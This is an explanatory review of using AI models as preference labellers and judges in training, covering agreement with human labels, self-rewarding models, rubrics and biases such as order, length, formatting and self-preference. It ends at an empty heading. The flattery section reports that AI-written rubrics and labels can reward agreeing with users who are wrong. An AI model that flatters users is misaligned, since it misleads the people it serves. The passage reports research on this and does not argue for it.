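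| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting policy | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| Small AI labeller against starting policy | 68 | 59 | not tested | not tested |
| Small AI labeller, direct scoring, against starting policy | 74 | 65 | 66 | not reported |

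The two sources of labels gave similar results, with no statistically significant differences. The evaluators saw only about 2,000 prompts across all the experiments, so they could have missed a true difference of a few points. The length correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It removed more than half of the gain on summaries, where both trained policies produced text about a fifth longer than the starting policy's.

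On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, AI labels did clearly better than human labels. Evaluators rated 88% of replies from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting policy.

Policies trained with human labels and with AI labels did equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, although their reward models differed in accuracy. Reward models trained on human labels had a preference accuracy of 79.3% on summaries and 76.0% on helpful dialogue, against 74.2% and 67.8% for those trained on AI labels. This comparison favours human labels, because the same annotators provided the test labels and the human training labels. But even between two policies trained with AI labels, the one with the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) did worse, losing 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length.

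The study's estimate of 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one was rough. It used GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and a public price list for human annotation. It also included the cost of processing the prompt only once for each order of the responses, but a labeller that writes out its reasoning normally has to process the prompt twice. Counting both passes would raise the cost of an AI label to about 11 cents, still a sixth of the price of a human one.

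### How much of the gain comes from a stronger labeller

A policy trained on AI labels might improve because preference labels teach it well, or just because the labels come from a better model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that open-source developers often used GPT-3.5 to write the answers that the policy first learned to imitate, then used the stronger GPT-4 to supply the preference labels. The researchers tested what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the answers as well.

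"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared ways of training several open models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Models that imitated GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest usually had win rates more than ten points higher than models that imitated GPT-3.5 on all of them. But models that imitated GPT-4 on all the prompts did at least as well. If the first stage already used GPT-4's answers, preference training added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The model that supplied the labels also judged the trained models, which should have favoured preference training.

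Sharma and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs contained too few good answers. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a strong model's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. Preference labels on the weak model's answers improve it, but they cannot reinforce good answers that it never gives. Training it to imitate the strong model improves it more.

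Sharma and colleagues may also have limited what preference training could add by pairing an answer from the model being imitated with one from the policy. When GPT-4 both wrote the first answer and labelled the pair, it probably chose its own answer most of the time, so training on the labels mainly made the policy imitate GPT-4 a little more. They report that this design worked better than comparing two of the policy's own answers, so they did not choose it to make AI feedback look bad.

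The criticism applies to the improvement over a starting policy, not to the comparison with human labels in the Google study, where both policies had the same starting point. That study also shows that a stronger labeller is not always necessary. In its direct-scoring experiment on helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

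Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. Choosing an answer is easier for people than writing one, but a comparison by an AI model can cost more than an answer because the model has to read two answers first. Imitation also requires a better model to imitate, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

### Models that label their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B supply its own preference labels. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of five. A version of the model had written the scoring examples, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had.

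The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each of them three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs. The improved model produced 6,942 pairs for the second round.

On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, unsurprisingly, since a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the correct solution. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make judging easier by having the model assess its reasoning one step at a time.

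The model relied on more outside help than the method's name suggests. A chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preference labels, wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions to help decide when each round should stop. Human preferences could therefore influence the result through both of these models and through the initial examples.

Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off eventually. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), this happens quickly because most such methods train a model to answer better but not to judge better. In that paper, the model also evaluates its own judgments and learns from the results. This raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The researchers added no human labels, but Meta had already used human feedback to train the original model.

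### Rubrics and practice in 2025 and 2026

A rubric breaks a judgment into separate criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. The labeller decides whether a response meets each criterion, either one at a time or, as in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), all in a single query. If v is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it misses, and w is the criterion's weight, then

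score = Σ w × v / Σ w

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer that misses only the optional one scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. An answer that misses only the essential one, advice to call an ambulance, still scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Fixed weights can thus give a dangerous answer too high a score. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they showed the labeller the rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10.

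A small Qwen model was trained with different rewards and tested on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics written by doctors.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
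| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

When an AI model was given a reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones. Without one, its rubrics were less useful, so some expert input still helped, although a stronger AI model can also write the reference answers in this method. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

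HealthBench also favoured rubrics, because it uses them for grading and because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the final answers. In a related experiment, rubrics improved scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with plain scoring. The largest relative gain on HealthBench was 31%.

Rubrics written by AI models can lack needed criteria, reward the worse response, or include overlapping criteria, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Meta. For example, if one criterion rewards detail and another rewards thoroughness, a long answer may get credit twice. The researchers split broad criteria into narrower ones, remove those that are redundant or reward the worse response, and give less weight to those that tend to be correlated.

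*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces human involvement further by having the policy write the rubrics for its own training. Rubrics can also supplement rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes one project in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

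At least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, still pays people for preference labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes training meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in a written constitution. The card doesn't give the proportions of human and AI labels, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still relies on people mainly to judge helpfulness, as it did in 2022.

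## How often AI labels agree with human labels

A developer who wants to replace human annotators with an AI labeller can have both label the same pairs and count how often their labels match. Published figures range from about 50%, the rate expected by chance, to over 90%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers count agreement and which pairs they choose, and most of the rest comes from differences between tasks.

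### Raw agreement, kappa and ties

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Some of this agreement happens by chance, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and an AI model each compare 100 answers from a newly trained policy with answers from its starting version.

| | AI prefers new answer | AI prefers old answer |
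|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new answer | 82 | 8 |
| Person prefers old answer | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 pairs, which looks good. But each prefers the new answer 90% of the time. Two labellers choosing at random at that rate would both pick the new answer in 81% of cases and the old one in 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

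kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The AI model picks the policy that usually wins, but it misses most of the exceptions. Of the ten old answers that the person preferred, the model picked only two.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If one label covers 95% of items, chance agreement is 90.5%, so a labeller with 90% agreement does slightly worse than chance. The effect is milder in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where experts and AI models compared research plans. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, presumably because Gemini chose the more common label more often.

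Preference pairs for a reward model largely avoid this problem, because developers can shuffle the order of the responses so that the first and second are preferred equally often. Chance agreement is then one half, and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1.

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate even more. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compares emotional-support replies, pairs of AI judges agreed on 66% to 76% of items when a tie counted as a label of its own. The same judges agreed on 82% to 91% of the items that neither had called a tie. Leaving out ties removes the most closely matched pairs of replies, which makes agreement easier.

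### AI models compared with other people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish AI models as judges. In its MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Those figures leave out ties, including pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. This removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Leaving out ties raised agreement rates more for weaker judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-3.5 agreed with users almost as often as GPT-4 did when ties were excluded (83% against 87%), but only about half of GPT-3.5's comparisons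 counted. With ties included, GPT-3.5 agreed with users 54% of the time, against 64% for GPT-4.

Like a reward model, an AI labeller can exceed the human agreement rate by making fewer random errors. If the errors are independent and both responses win equally often,

2 × (AI–human agreement) − 1 = (1 − 2e_AI) × (1 − 2e_human)

where each e is an error rate. Agreement of 81% between people means that each person is right about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% then implies that it was right about 94% of the time. "Right" here only means matching what people would choose without random error. If GPT-4 and the annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, the calculation makes GPT-4 look better than it is.

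Newer studies have compared AI models with people on a wide range of tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared their scores for proposed scientific laws, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared their checks of chatbot replies for undesirable behaviour, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared their choices between replies in dementia-care conversations. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared AI models with user experience (UX) experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI models on 1,994 items, each with three human labels.

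| Study | Kappa, AI and people | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity of a law | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *Judge's Verdict*, best model | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations*, GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| The same, GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

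The two columns are not always comparable. In the dementia-care study, the AI model's kappa of 0.64 measures its agreement with the majority of three annotators, while the human kappa of 0.52 measures agreement between individuals. A majority contains less random error than one person's labels. Under the same assumptions as before, a typical annotator compared with the majority of three others would also reach a kappa of about 0.64, so the AI model was roughly as good as one annotator. The same correction makes the UX results look worse. That study treats 0.72 as the ceiling for its AI judge, but it also compared the judge with a majority, and a typical expert's agreement with a majority should be higher than 0.72.

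In *Judge's Verdict*, half of the 54 models had a kappa within the human range or slightly above it. General ability was a poor predictor of which ones did. For example, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had a higher kappa than GPT-4.1.

AI models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran Qwen3-32B three times on MT-Bench comparisons, and it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Switching off the randomness in its output did not make it more accurate. On a test of whether summaries contain false claims, its accuracy was 79.4% in a typical run, 79.2% without randomness and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs.

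### Agreement by task

*HRLAIF* tested GPT-3.5's labels on different kinds of prompt, and people checked 500 pairs from each main category. The second column gives the results when GPT-3.5 could check final answers against an answer key. Ties are excluded.

| Type of prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | not used |
| Maths | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
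| Others (reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries) | 56.6% | not used |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

If the errors are random, matching one error-free label takes about three AI labels for open questions and about 80 for maths. The AI labels for multiple-choice questions are no better than chance, so collecting more of them would not help. GPT-3.5 tended to prefer detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

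These errors affected the trained policy. On 240 Chinese test prompts, people preferred a policy trained on GPT-3.5's unaided labels to its starting version 58.1% of the time, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The new answers gave more explanation, and some of it was wrong. A policy trained on labels based on answer keys won 56.9% of comparisons, and the satisfactory share rose to 65.0%. These changes in satisfaction amount to only 11 and 5 prompts, but the average score on standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding also fell with the unaided labels, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. It did not change with the answer keys.

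Current models often disagree with experts about long documents. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested models including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. When the models judged which of two clinical reviews showed more insight, they matched the experts 49.8% of the time on average. In another case, a chatbot's 12,000-token reply to a chemistry question barely addressed what the user asked. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

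Some of these failures occur because the labeller lacks information the experts have. Chen and colleagues found that giving models a reference answer raised their accuracy at checking long solutions from 55% to 82%. A rubric raised agreement on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.20 to 0.62. Rubrics did not help with the clinical reviews, perhaps because it is hard to write down what counts as insight.

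*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests AI judges on creative writing, which has no correct answers to check against. Its 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts were chosen so that neither text had obvious errors and at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same one. The 14 AI judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, about 55% in English and 52% in Chinese. The two sets had different prompts and annotators, so language may not be the cause of the difference. The best judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7% in English. Chen and colleagues tested several newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on part of the same dataset, and these scored between 53% and 59%.

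A small reward model that writes out its reasoning matched 81.8% of the English preferences, so they were not random. The paper's abstract gives this as the result for such models in general, but it is the highest of three scores, which averaged 67%. The paper also reports large differences between genres, some of which are based on very few pairs. All but one of the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs.

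*LitBench* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about creative writing, that the strongest general-purpose models judge stories almost as well as models trained specifically for the task. Its labels come from readers' votes on Reddit, and its story pairs were not filtered for errors in the same way, so some may have been easier to judge.

AI models and people agree more about safety, especially when the question is concrete. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users with signs of psychosis. Kappa between individual models and the human consensus ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on a criterion called "Embellishes", which requires more interpretation.

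On every task, agreement falls when the two responses are similar in quality. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were evenly matched and nearly always when one was much better. People also agree with each other less on close pairs. In the dementia-care study, kappa between annotators was 0.78 when the replies came from models of very different quality and 0.43 when the models were close. The IFLLM pairs came from good chatbots, so similar quality may also help explain why language models scored only 53% to 55% on them without training. Training pairs often consist of two answers from the same policy, so agreement on them is likely to be lower than on a benchmark that compares strong and weak models.

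AI labels can differ from human labels even when the two responses are not close in quality. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text and images, includes only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. People score over 90% on it, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66% to 75%.

### When the human label is wrong

If a question has a correct answer, an AI labeller can disagree with people because the people are wrong. In the MT-Bench study, the researchers showed annotators GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. A confident explanation may have persuaded some of them, but others had probably made a mistake.

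JudgeBench tests correctness directly, with pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on 350 JudgeBench pairs and 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which has more ordinary questions about chat quality and safety.

| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% |
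| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |

OpenAI's models improved by more than 20 points on JudgeBench but by less than two on RewardBench. The Skywork reward model is among the best on RewardBench but no better than GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench. Predicting which answer people like is evidently a different skill from working out which answer is correct, and recent progress has mostly been in identifying correct answers.

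Wrong labels also lower AI judges' scores. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck items without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. On 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether evidence supports an answer, GPT-6 disagreed with 32 labels. Only 4 of these disagreements still counted as errors after the recheck, which raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3%. The true figure may be a little lower. Apart from a few controls, the team member rechecked only answers where GPT-6 or a second AI judge had disagreed with the label, so wrong labels that both judges agreed with would have gone unnoticed.

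The same study found that GPT-5.4 matched human labels on only 56% of longer answers without supporting evidence, although its average stated confidence was 96%. Li and colleagues conclude that no judge they tested is usable for this task. They may be right, but they did not recheck the human labels for these answers, and their audit shows how misleading HaluEval's labels can be.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test in which a model must usually pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In June 2025 the best AI labeller, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 75.0% in Li and colleagues' study, but on only 100 items, so its true score could easily be eight points higher or lower. Not all of the benchmark's labels come from humans. For example, an answer to a factual question counts as accurate if two language models independently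 label it accurate.

Part of RewardBench 2 tests models on questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "green". Choosing between right answers is closer to a matter of taste, and forcing a choice creates a preference that people may not have.

### How one labeller can erase differences between people

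Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are experts who like brief answers and 40% are beginners who like detailed ones. Two random users agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An AI labeller that always prefers the brief answer agrees with a random user 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible without knowing who the user is. It exceeds the human agreement rate by ignoring the beginners' preference. A labeller that chose the detailed answer 40% of the time, as users do, would agree with them only 52% of the time.

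Labels from a mixed group of users would lead a reward model to score brief answers 0.41 points higher. The AI labels would keep widening that gap, because the AI picks the brief answer every time. A developer could also use the human labels to train separate reward models for experts and beginners, which isn't possible with the AI labels because they don't reflect the difference between the two groups.

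Some evidence suggests that AI labellers agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared research ideas. The two models gave the same label 82% of the time, two people 44% of the time, and a model and a person 64% to 65% of the time. However, most disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. Two people preferred opposite ideas on only 10% of pairs, and the two models did so on about 7%. These figures compare individual labellers, so they do not show whether the models agree more with one social group than another.

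AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much variety using several of them restores. In the psychosis study, Qwen had a kappa of 0.68 with the human consensus and Gemini 0.75. Their kappa with each other was 0.70, but it would have been about 0.51 (0.68 × 0.75) if their errors were independent. A majority vote of Qwen, Gemini and Kimi reached 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than Gemini alone, whereas independent errors would have given about 0.85. Both estimates for independent errors assume that the two labels were equally common.

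*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found a similar result with eight AI judges. Their majority vote matched human judgments less well than a single small Qwen model trained on human preferences did.

Another option is to fit a labeller to each person. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) did this with expert ratings of stories. The researchers' method predicted individual ratings better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they consider it especially useful where annotators disagree. It still needs ratings from the people it is meant to imitate.

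### Equal agreement, different policies

Two unbiased labellers with the same average agreement with people can still be good at different things. If one matches people on 90% of maths pairs and 60% of writing pairs, and the other does the reverse, both score 75% on an even mixture. But a policy trained on the first labeller's labels would be better at maths and worse at writing than one trained on the second's.

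Malik and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicts the final result, using reward models rather than labellers. In their first test, a fixed policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The correlation was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models built on the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts gave about equally good policies, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different starting model, and these often failed to improve the policy.

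## Systematic biases in AI labels and their effect on training

An AI labeller can agree with people on most pairs and still be biased in one direction on the rest. Accuracy figures tend to hide this because they measure only how often the labeller agrees with people. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four models compared had a length bias. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of a pair of answers, such as their order, and see whether the label changes.

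### Order of presentation

A labeller that judges only content should pick the same answer when the two answers swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of chatbot answers to 21 models in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The Gemini and GPT figures may overstate the bias in normal use, because the researchers switched off those models' built-in reasoning. Qwen gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again, so a labeller can be highly consistent despite a strong bias.

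Older open models are much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families released in 2024 and found that swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain this, because a labeller that makes independent mistakes at rate e gives different verdicts in the two orders with probability 2e(1 − e), which is never more than one half.

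The size of the bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a gap of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more balanced, at 68 and 38 pairs respectively. Order bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and summaries of the same text may be harder to tell apart than chatbot answers.

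An AI judge is not always guessing when its verdict changes with the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects, so it detected the flaw inconsistently. But when it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to a newer Claude model.

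Reasoning at length may largely remove position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that order had almost no effect on models that do so, although its tests used multiple-choice questions and sets of documents instead of pairs of answers. Position bias is also the easiest bias to correct in AI labels, because a second query with the answers swapped costs little and the model does not remember the first. A person has to be paid again to judge the same pair and may repeat their earlier choice.

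### Length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias by having a language model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. A second test presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased labeller should call every pair a tie. The table shows how often each model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus how often it chose the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

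| Model | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but Claude's result is compatible with no bias. Some of the expanded answers may also have been easier to follow, and no human raters compared them.

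All five models usually chose the longer answer when the extra length was useful. They chose a complete answer over the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become small. Across their 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers often contain more useful information, so even an unbiased labeller should favour them somewhat. A correlation of almost exactly zero for every model may result from how the researchers calculated it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons derived from AI rankings. This is a mild preference, and some of it may reflect longer answers being better.

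Human labels seem to have a similar problem. In Google's comparison, policies trained on human or AI labels both wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their win rates equally. On that evidence, AI labels are no worse than human ones in this respect.

### Formatting and tone

AI labellers appear to be more biased by formatting than people are. Two people judged 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is very small, so people's true rate could be ten points higher or lower, but the most biased models would still be well above it. The study covers models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

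A confident tone is harder to isolate, because removing a word such as "probably" changes an answer's meaning as well as its tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) handles a similar difficulty when testing for a preference for vague answers. It has a model rewrite an answer to touch on many topics without detail, then rewrite that version to be concrete at about the same length, so length can't explain which one wins. A comparable test for tone could use wrong answers to factual questions and check whether a confident version wins more often than a hesitant one.

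Soumik did not test tone. The closest evidence comes from HRLAIF, where GPT-3.5 preferred well-presented answers. A human annotator who can't check an answer may be swayed by presentation just as easily.

### Text from the same or a related model

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To account for this, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated answers from the same model family. No model judged its own text, though some judged text from a related model.

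| Family that wrote the answer | Win rate with a judge from the same family | Average win rate with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges each raised their own family's win rate by about 7.6 points. Adjusting for which answer people preferred did not reduce the effect. In the first column of results alone, the Qwen judge looks biased and the Yi judge looks fair, because Qwen's answers won more often with every judge and Yi's won less often.

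Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when another model's was better, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more than for the replacements. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than for the replacements. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked lost statistical significance. Much of the apparent self-preference came from judges being unsure about questions they couldn't answer well.

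Newer models give mixed results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a cue by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements. The models then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing whose they were. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every judge ranked them among the best. After adjusting for differences in quality and excluding two models whose scores varied too little to be informative, the researchers found no overall self-preference.

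Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was their own rather than another model's, whether or not this was true. Developers can avoid this bias by not telling the labeller who wrote an answer.

Hiding the author may not remove self-preference when the labeller judges ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to medical questions, and neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of the author explained this. Familiarity is the most likely reason for the difference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict each word or part of a word in their own family's answers about twice as well as in other families' answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured family preference by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with self-preference disappearing when models had no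 text of their own to judge.

Familiarity can influence training even when both answers in a pair come from the same policy, because the labeller may prefer the one that reads more like its own writing. Over thousands of pairs, this would push the policy towards the labeller's style. People also have stylistic preferences, but theirs don't favour one developer's model in this way.

### Flattery

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a test for flattery must account for whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. When two answers differed in how strongly they agreed, people chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and 52% of the time in Community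 Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

This preference is partly justified, because it was also common when the user's claim was valid. But in Chatbot Arena, people favoured agreement even more when users were wrong about moral or interpersonal matters. The more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Human labels can therefore reward flattery, but how much depends on who the annotators are and what they judge.

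AI labels depend heavily on the rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer could easily approve a rubric for "supportiveness" without noticing a line like that. The study did not have AI models relabel the human datasets, so it doesn't show whether people or AI labellers favour flattery more.

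### Culture and politics

Cultural and political lean is harder to measure because people may disagree about which answer is neutral. One could write equally long and well-argued answers for and against a policy and check whether the labeller favours one side, or compare how often it agrees with different groups of annotators. The audits by Norman, Soumik and Awuni and their colleagues use neither test, so they don't estimate this bias.

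*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* covers English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Japanese, and finds stronger order effects outside English. Labels for speakers of the other four languages may therefore be less reliable, even if the labeller has no political lean.

Human labels also reflect the people who provide them, as the differences between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggest. But a developer can recruit a broader group of annotators or give more weight to underrepresented groups. If many developers use the same AI labeller, its bias can spread to all their models.

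### How training magnifies a bias

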